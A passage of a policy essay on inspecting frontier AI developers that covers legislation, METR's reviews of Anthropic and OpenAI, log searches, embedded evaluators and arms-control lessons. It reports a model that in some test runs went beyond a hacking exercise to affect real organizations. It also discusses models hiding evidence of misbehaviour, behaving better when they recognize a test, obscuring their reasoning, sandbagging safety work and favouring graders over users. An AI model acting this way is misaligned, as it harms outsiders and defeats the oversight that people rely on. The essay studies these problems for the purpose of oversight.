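On the day Trahan released the updated summary, three other House members proposed a different bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

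The SAFE AI Act is broadly similar to the FRONTIER Act. The clearest difference is that it would let states set stronger rules, whereas the July text of the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on the subjects it covers. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still taking advice on the text when they published the outline. Their most useful addition would be a clear duty to correct serious problems that outside assessors find, with a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

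### What the states can enforce

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of their models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers.

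New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The act's duties begin on January 1, 2027.

Neither law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. California can fine a developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it, but someone has to find out first. This makes the protection for employees one of the most important parts of SB 53.

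The FRONTIER Act is weaker on whistleblowing. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Like any member of the public, employees could still confidentially report a critical safety incident. But a company can break the rules without causing an incident, and the July text doesn't protect an employee from being fired for reporting it. Since insiders may be the only people who know about a hidden training run, an inspection law should include that protection.

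### Voluntary testing before release

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It asks developers to submit their models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government op-ed by two members of Congress.

Government testers could use those 30 days to find a dangerous ability before the public can use the model. But a developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model despite a warning, so the arrangement works best with companies that are already willing to act on one.

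In a September letter to the US Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups welcomed the leading companies' recent voluntary commitments to transparency but argued that these go only as far as the companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government.

Government testers in the United States and Britain have examined some AI models, though the developer usually decides whether they get access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. The FRONTIER Act would make outside assessment compulsory for the largest developers but let each choose its own licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

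### Reaching the data center

None of these arrangements would do much to find a hidden cluster. The EU's information and access requests go to model providers. An IVO's right of access applies to the very large developer that hired it. A company that owns a data center and rents out the chips would have no duties under either procedure unless it also developed models.

Suppose a developer secretly rents 10,000 chips through a shell company and trains an undeclared model on them. The IVO can ask the developer for all its records, and the developer would break the law by hiding them. But the IVO has no right to ask the data center's owner who is using the chips, or to read the building's electricity meter.

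An IVO could still do simple compute accounting. It could ask for the developer's cloud invoices, chip purchase records and electricity bills, which it reasonably needs, and compare them with the training runs the developer has declared. This would catch careless concealment or a secret project run on the company's own budget, but not a developer that paid for the chips through someone else's accounts.

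Legislators could close part of this gap by requiring large data centers to keep records of their customers and show those records to an inspector examining one of the customers. The government could separately require chips to be registered. Without such measures, inspectors using these laws can mostly check whether a known developer's declarations are correct, but they would still have trouble finding what was left undeclared.

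### Do the powers come too late?

Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act begins too late because the bill lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

The criticism of the bill's record-keeping rules is fair. Developers and IVOs would have to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but the July text doesn't list the logs developers must keep while training or using a model. An IVO that arrived in June might find that the company had deleted its January logs under an ordinary storage policy. The bill could require developers to keep logs of training and internal use, and to file a daily hash of them so that an IVO could detect later changes.

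The assessments would also take a long time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing very large developers would have a year from the first suitable license to hire an IVO. The first report could come six months later. Even if the Under Secretary issued a license the day the rules were ready, the first report might arrive two years after the bill became law. Frontier training compute would have grown about sixteenfold by then if it kept growing at the past decade's rate.

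The delay could be much longer, because the year doesn't begin until the Under Secretary licenses an IVO with the capacity to do the work. Before issuing a license, the Under Secretary has to find that the applicant's methods are adequate, and those methods may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods that nobody has developed. If the same is true of IVO assessments, a careful Under Secretary might license nobody, and no developer would have to be assessed. Congress could avoid this by setting a fixed date on which government testers would begin a simpler assessment if no IVO was ready.

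The objection is weaker in emergencies. The Secretary can act before a release, during training or against internal use, without waiting for an IVO's report. Developers would also have to report most critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But the Secretary can only act on a danger they know about. The bill gives the government no general right to test a model itself, so before the first IVO starts work, the Secretary would depend mainly on developers' own reports, incident reports and tips.

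Of these arrangements, only the voluntary one sets a period for testing before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish its transparency report when it releases a model, and no assessor would have to approve the model first. The EU can investigate early but doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release either.

A mandatory waiting period would answer the objection, but it would delay many harmless models. Legislators could limit it to models that reach a new level of danger in early tests, and let the developer release the model if the testers hadn't finished after 30 days. That would give the testers a chance to stop a dangerous release without letting an understaffed agency block ordinary ones.

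### Who sets the standard?

Critics also object that these laws let developers write the rules that inspectors check. A developer might promise to delay any model that scores above 80% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If a model scored 75% and testers then found that it could help a beginner grow a pathogen, the developer could still release it without breaking its promise. A company that makes strict, specific promises is also easier to fine than one that makes vague ones.

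This objection is strongest against SB 53, which mostly holds companies to what they have published. It also applies to the yearly audit that the FRONTIER Act would require of large developers, in which the auditor would check whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework.

An IVO would go further by judging whether the framework is adequate. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for all frameworks. But the bill's standard for adequate protection is loose. It requires enough risk mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

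Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and has a 2% yearly chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes by simple arithmetic. Most people probably wouldn't accept those odds from a chemical plant. The bill doesn't prescribe a method, so one IVO could give more weight to the worst outcomes, but another could just as reasonably approve the model. The bill also doesn't specify whether a company's own profits count as benefits, or whether the people who bear the risk have to share in the benefits.

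The EU depends less on the provider's promises, because the AI Office can order a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk even if the provider has followed its own plan. In practice, the office may still start from that plan, because the provider knows the model best and the office is short of staff.

If the government set the standards, as ARI and its allies want, companies would find it harder to choose easy tests. But officials would also lack reliable methods, and a detailed rule could soon be out of date. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to set the maximum acceptable risk and let developers propose how to stay below it. An inspector could then reject a plan that didn't keep risk below the limit, even if the developer had followed it perfectly.

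## Examining models, records and staff inside a developer

Inspectors inside a company still have to check whether its account of its models is true. They can read its risk reports, interview staff, test models, search logs and look for incidents the company didn't report. None of this requires new hardware. Outsiders have already done most of it at Anthropic and OpenAI, though by agreement rather than under the audit rights that the FRONTIER Act would create. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

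### Reading the risk report

A risk report is a developer's written case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors should read the report first because it contains the claims they need to test.

Inspectors need the private version of a company's risk report, since the company can leave important doubts out of the public one. Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied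 a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Inspectors also need the evidence behind the report. METR (2026) reviewed the February edition with access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with only the public text can find a gap in the reasoning but can't tell whether the company has evidence that would fill it.

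### Interviewing staff

Staff can explain what a number means and describe changes that nobody wrote down or that a benchmark would not show. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research between August and October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that the team used to skip some experiments that would take a day or two, but was trying far more ideas with AI's help.

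Inspectors can't take what staff tell them at face value. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

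Inspectors need to choose whom they interview and hold the interviews without a manager in the room. For a more limited assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) interviewed one member of the team there that tracks AI's effect on research. One well-informed person can answer factual questions, but an inspector who interviews only that person won't learn whether colleagues disagree. In the longer study, METR found that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

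### Testing models with and without safeguards

Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate software that blocks them. Inspectors should test a model with its safeguards on to see what an ordinary user could get from it. They should also test it with them off to see what it can do, including for a thief who copies the weights and removes the safeguards.

Inspectors need a special version of the model for the tests without safeguards. They also need its visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem, because a correct answer may hide a worrying plan. Companies have sometimes given this access, as when each participant in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shared its most capable internal models with their unedited reasoning. An inspector who can use only the public product might mistake a refusal for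 an inability, and would learn nothing about models the company keeps for itself.

Even a tester with good access can run out of tasks hard enough to show a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

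Testers also have to repeat each test, because a model may misbehave only some of the time. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the testers had run the exercise only five times, they would have had about a 31% chance, or (34/43)⁵, of missing this behavior.

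### Searching the logs

Logs of internal use record what staff asked a model to do and what it did. Inspectors need the original logs, a list of all the systems that produce them, and the alerts from the company's own monitoring. If they get only a summary, they can't tell what the company forgot to search.

A developer's own search can miss relevant records. After learning that models might have broken into real systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing a full set of records for METR therefore helped expose the gap before METR had read any of them.

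Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other cases as serious. Reading the flagged transcripts at one a minute would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so inspectors can't check such a search by reading them all.

Random samples don't help much either. If inspectors read 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the software had discarded and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained an incident. That would still allow for up to about 470,000 incidents. A better check is to add known incidents to the logs and count how many the search finds.

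Inspectors should also test the monitoring that runs while staff use the models. METR's publications list describes two such exercises. In one, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. In the other, earlier exercise, a METR employee found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in the same way. METR also warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, so inspectors should check that a model can't change or delete the logs of its own actions.

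### Checking that incidents were reported

Inspectors check incident reporting by comparing the alerts from the monitoring system, the cases staff investigated, and the reports the company sent to the authorities. An alert that nobody investigated may point to a missed incident. If staff investigated a serious case but the company did not report it, the company may have broken the law.

Inspectors need the company's internal case files, including cases that staff closed as harmless, to check whether its reports leave anything out. With the reports alone, they could check only whether what was reported is correct.

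Outside testers can provide an independent check. The UK AI Security Institute published its account of the Claude Mythos 5 incident on August 4, 2026. Anthropic published its assessment on October 23, alongside another independent report, so readers could compare the company's explanation with independent ones. When an incident occurs during a company's private use of a model, normally no one outside the company sees it.

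### How access limits the conclusions

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied widely, and they affected what METR could conclude. For example, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an API for ten business days and made no judgment about whether the model was misaligned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used far more of the company's internal data.

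| METR's work in 2026 | Main access | Main limit | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | API for ten business days, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Depended mostly on information from Anthropic | Could review and edit it, with METR's final approval |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | API for ten business days | No assessment of alignment | Could review and edit it, with METR's final approval |
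| Review of the misalignment case (October) | The internal risk report | No direct access to the evidence behind it | Could veto or redact it |
| Study of research speed (November) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | No hands-on tests of unreleased models | Could redact non-public information |

Even with more access, METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models in the study of research speed, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. A complete inspection would combine that study's access to records with hands-on tests of the models.

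### METR's review of the misalignment case

In the October review, METR checked Anthropic's safety argument about misalignment. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It divided its argument into eight smaller claims, which come down to this:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from the company.
- The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.
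- Misalignment that appears only in certain situations may have gone unnoticed, but the expected harm is low.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment. For unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does, Anthropic says only that this is "somewhat likely".
- Anthropic has considered the important threats, and the risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

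Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might have more hidden abilities, or recognize tests more often, than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence Anthropic described would support its claims, but could not check the description against the company's logs.

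Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

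These judgments are consistent. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, the risk is low whatever its goals are. But that argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the parts of its case that METR found least convincing. This could happen soon. In its November study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. At twice the earlier rate, a yearly inspection would cover as much progress as two years used to bring.

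In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if people had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers may lose this kind of evidence too, because a developer can't offer it for a model it keeps for internal use.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but did not use it and made no redactions. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments and reported that none of these changes affected its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future work.

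### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since agreed to let outsiders work in their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It compares the team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and a workspace.

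A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organizations, each with its own task. According to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR will look for strange behavior that the company's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will analyze signals inside a model during training.

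Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls. The work covers training, evaluations and internal deployment, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The research organization Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

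| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Open-ended, as announced | Four months for Apollo Research's team of six, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Similar access to an employee's | A separate task for each organization |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organization publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
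| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information, but a committee of its board can read the full reports |

Anthropic's arrangement is better for following an unexpected lead. If METR's staff see something odd in a test, they may be able to look for it in the logs and then ask the engineer responsible. Transluce, by contrast, could find that a test misses deception but have no right to check whether the model had deceived anyone in internal use. The advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that it brings in four organizations with different methods, which are less likely to share a blind spot. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, but gives them less access and narrower publishing rights.

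OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible partners.

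A developer's power to redact evidence can matter as much as whether it lets inspectors in. METR's study of research speed began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4. White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

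METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Every inspection agreement should include such a right. Without it, readers can't tell whether the developer removed nothing from a report or removed its main evidence.

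### Why a clean test result may mislead

A model that recognizes when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in normal use. In the March review, METR thought this awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that models' awareness of tests affects their behavior, and that models can increasingly favor what the grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses.

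Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are seriously misaligned, and a test catches 90 of them without flagging any sound models. Ten misaligned models then pass along with 900 sound ones, so a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If misaligned models recognize the test and behave well 80% of the time, the test catches only 18 and the other 82 pass. A model that passes then has about an 8% chance of being misaligned, only slightly below the 10% chance before the test.

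Inspectors can look for signs of this in a model's visible reasoning, but a model may not write down everything that led to its answer, so a monitor might see only a harmless explanation. In the March review, METR recommended deeper investigation of misaligned reasoning that a model obscures. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine controls.

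A model can also perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic's risk report lists it among the threats. Suppose a model completes 20% of the graded items on a set of coding tasks that the company presents as capabilities research. On matched tasks presented as safety research, it completes only 10% and doesn't mention that it is holding back.

An inspector who saw only the safety tasks would underestimate the model's capabilities. Comparing the two versions would reveal the difference only with enough tasks. If the scores were 10% and 20%, inspectors would need about 200 independent tasks in each version for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

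Sandbagging could also affect inspectors' own methods. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, and METR used free access to Anthropic's models mostly for data analysis. There is no sign that Claude did either job badly on purpose. But a model that quietly does worse on safety work could also search poorly for incidents, so inspectors should repeat part of the search with another company's model or their own software.

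### Combining evidence and staying longer

Inspection can still be useful despite these problems, because inspectors don't have to rely on one test. Logs of a model's internal use may show it behaving differently than it did in an exercise. Researchers can study the model's internal signals even when it writes down little of its reasoning. Staff may have noticed something the tests didn't cover.

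Combining methods helps more if they fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss half of all serious problems independently, together they miss only one in eight. But if all three depend on the model's visible reasoning, a plan the model doesn't write down could get past them all, and inspectors might still miss close to half. A regime should therefore require some evidence that doesn't come from the model's own words, such as records of its actions or measurements of its internal signals.

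Inspectors who stay at a company can also compare versions of a model as it develops. Suppose a model starts to hold back on safety work partway through reinforcement learning. An inspector who repeated the same matched tasks throughout training could see when the model's safety work began to fall behind its other work, and ask the company to investigate before its staff relied on the model for safety research. Testing only the finished model might reveal the gap but would not show when it began.

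This requires inspectors to be present from before training starts until staff are using the model. Transluce's six weeks are enough to review a set of tests but probably not to follow a model for that long. Apollo Research's four months might be enough, if OpenAI trains a suitable model in that time. A regulator could instead tie the length of an inspection to the model's development, so that inspectors would not have to leave halfway through a training run.

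## Choosing the inspectors and protecting secrets

Anyone who looks closely enough to catch a violation will also see things the owner wants to keep secret. A regulator choosing inspectors must therefore also decide how much they may see. A company might open its files to an auditor it hired but let a rival government's engineers see only locked cabinets.

### Five kinds of inspector

| Inspector | Independence | Skill | Speed | Risk of leaks |
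|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor the company hires and pays | Weak, because the company can replace it | Can be high | Fast | Low, though staff may later join a competitor |
| Licensed private body | Better, if the licensing authority protects it from the company | Can be high, but few such bodies exist | Slow to set up, then fast | Moderate, because one body may see several competitors' secrets |
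| Government staff | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Limited by public pay | Fast, given legal powers | Moderate, but high for foreign companies |
| Rival state | Eager to find violations, and perhaps to exaggerate them | High in a leading AI power | Slow to negotiate, then fast | Very high |
| International agency | Good, if no member state controls it | Limited by pay and staffing rules | Slow | High, because states can plant spies on its staff |

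These ratings are rough, but they show why domestic laws and treaties need different inspectors. A national regulator can choose among the first three and punish leaks through the country's courts. Two rival states have no common court, and each would distrust inspectors from the other.

Pay is a serious problem in hiring and keeping public inspectors. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chemical weapons inspectors also have to leave after seven years, so their agency already loses experienced people. An AI agency with the same rule would lose trained inspectors to the companies it inspects.

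### When the company pays its auditor

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $5 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If a critical report makes the developer 20 percentage points more likely to switch auditors, the report costs the auditor about $10 million on average. This can matter even if the auditor isn't corrupt, because it may give the client the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. Even if every auditor ignored this incentive, a developer that could choose among five would tend to pick the most lenient.

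The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem. For the yearly audit of large developers, it bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bars any payment that depends on the result. But a developer that dislikes the findings can still hire a different auditor the next year, even if the fee is flat.

For IVOs, which assess the very largest developers, the bill leaves most of the detail to the Under Secretary, whose regulations must cover an IVO's funding sources and the independence of its staff and leaders. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry to get a license, certify in every report that it had no conflicts of interest, and give up the license if it lost that independence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report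 every year on whether IVOs were independent.

The developer would still choose its own IVO. The bill sets no minimum contract length and no waiting period before an IVO's staff can take jobs with the developer. The ban on payments that depend on results appears only in the rules for the yearly audit, so it would apply to IVOs only if the Under Secretary extended it to them.

IVOs would also be largely protected from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may persuade firms to enter a risky new business, but it would leave the possible loss of an IVO's license as the main penalty for careless work.

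*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell to a client. It also warns against excluding everyone with industry ties, because that might leave too few qualified auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers how to separate who pays from who evaluates, including how to collect and distribute the money. Under one such arrangement, developers would pay a fee to the regulator, which would assign each of them an independent verification organization (IVO) for a fixed term, such as three years. Developers would still bear the cost but couldn't dismiss an IVO for writing a critical report.

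### Who inspected in past arms control treaties

Two teams at a research event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026 studied inspectors in arms control. They used a database of 99 provisions for checking compliance, from about 30 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues distinguish three models:

- **Party-on-party:** The states inspect each other. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.
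- **Agreement-established:** The treaty creates a new organization. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an example.
- **Delegated:** The treaty uses inspectors from an organization that already exists.

The number of parties to a treaty largely predicts who inspects. States inspected each other under 58 of the 61 bilateral provisions, according to *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026). In treaties with more than two parties, institutions carried out the inspections under almost half of the provisions. This is partly because mutual inspection takes more organizing as parties are added. Two states need to arrange only two sets of visits, but 50 states would need to arrange 2,450.

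Institutions account for only 21% of all provisions in the database, but they also carry out nine of the 13 "challenge" checks, which follow up a suspicion. Chennery and colleagues infer from this that an institution's credibility matters most when states are in dispute. However, 13 cases is a small sample, and the database records what treaties provide for, not how well it worked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected state has a powerful ally.

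For a treaty with many parties, they propose a new AI inspectorate. Its institutions would resemble the OPCW's, especially in how they involve industry. Its technical design would borrow from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), whose network of 337 facilities monitors for nuclear explosions. A global network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or at a state's request. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state would have to accuse a powerful one.

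The comparison with the CTBTO is the weak point. An explosion sends shock waves across borders whether or not the government responsible cooperates, but grid and cloud data come from companies and governments that may be under suspicion and could falsify the data. Automatic triggers would also need a very low false-alarm rate, or the inspectorate would waste visits on innocent sites and lose credibility.

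Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate. This order makes sense because a government can test inspection methods at home without giving secrets to a rival.

### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Three of them show the range:

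| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, refreshed twice a day and checked by analysts | Database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and company statements | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Extra reports by developers on incidents, audits and attempts to break their safeguards | Medium, because developers have to agree |
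| Itemized list of the nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the hardware in a data center | Low, because no international body can demand it |

The last rating applies to an international scheme, but a national government could require hardware lists by law without waiting for a new agency. Krawec also recommends comparing states' reports, inspectors' findings and public sources, as the IAEA does, because a cheater then has to keep three accounts consistent.

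The comparison fails for the many nuclear tools that depend on measuring material. Nobody can use the same kilogram of uranium in two places, so inspectors can add up what entered a plant, subtract what left, and check that the rest is still there. They can do the same with chips but not with model weights, because a developer can copy the weights and still have the original.

Nuclear inspectors also have objective standards for their measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable method can detect harmful behavior in an AI system before it occurs, and that attempts to read a model's internal workings don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that, unlike sarin, which has no civilian use, the same computing cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons.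 Procedures for chemical weapons inspections have largely held since 1997, but AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its methods.

### What an inspector could steal

The strongest objection to inspection is that it would give secrets to competitors or enemies. An AI data center has at least four kinds:

- **Weights.** A 200-gigabyte model fits on a memory card, and whoever copies it avoids the whole cost of training.
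- **Algorithms.** A better training method may take only a few sentences to describe, so an inspector could simply remember it.
- **Weak points.** A visitor can see where the power and cooling come in, how guards work and how the network is connected. All of this would help a saboteur or a hacker.
- **Military uses.** Prompts and outputs could reveal which targets an army is studying or which codes an intelligence agency is trying to break.

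Companies care most about the first two, which a competitor could use to catch up. States also have to worry that an inspector's notes will help an enemy in a war.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented most arms control. Arms races waste money and leave neither side better off, so states ought to agree to stop. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why they don't, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere, but those inspectors would also learn how to attack it.

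In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would use what it learns to attack or to build up its own forces. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no deal is possible.

Leaving out the discount for future periods, the floor is the lowest τ for which:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

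Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the total value the deal creates, so it is also the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose S is 15, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 20% chance of success per period, monitoring must have at least a 50% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 30%, the required chance of detection rises to about 90%. A state that can't safely accept monitoring with more than a 70% chance of detection can make a deal only in the first case.

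Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring reveals nothing that would help an enemy, a deal is always possible in their model, however tempting it is to cheat. Better ways to protect secrets could therefore help a treaty more than stronger penalties would.

The historical evidence comes from three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both hid its weapons programs and protected Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but American officials took its refusals as a sign of guilt. An AI treaty that treats every refusal as a violation could repeat this mistake.

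Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces, partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could see under construction.

In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF treaty, then realized that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, they used a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

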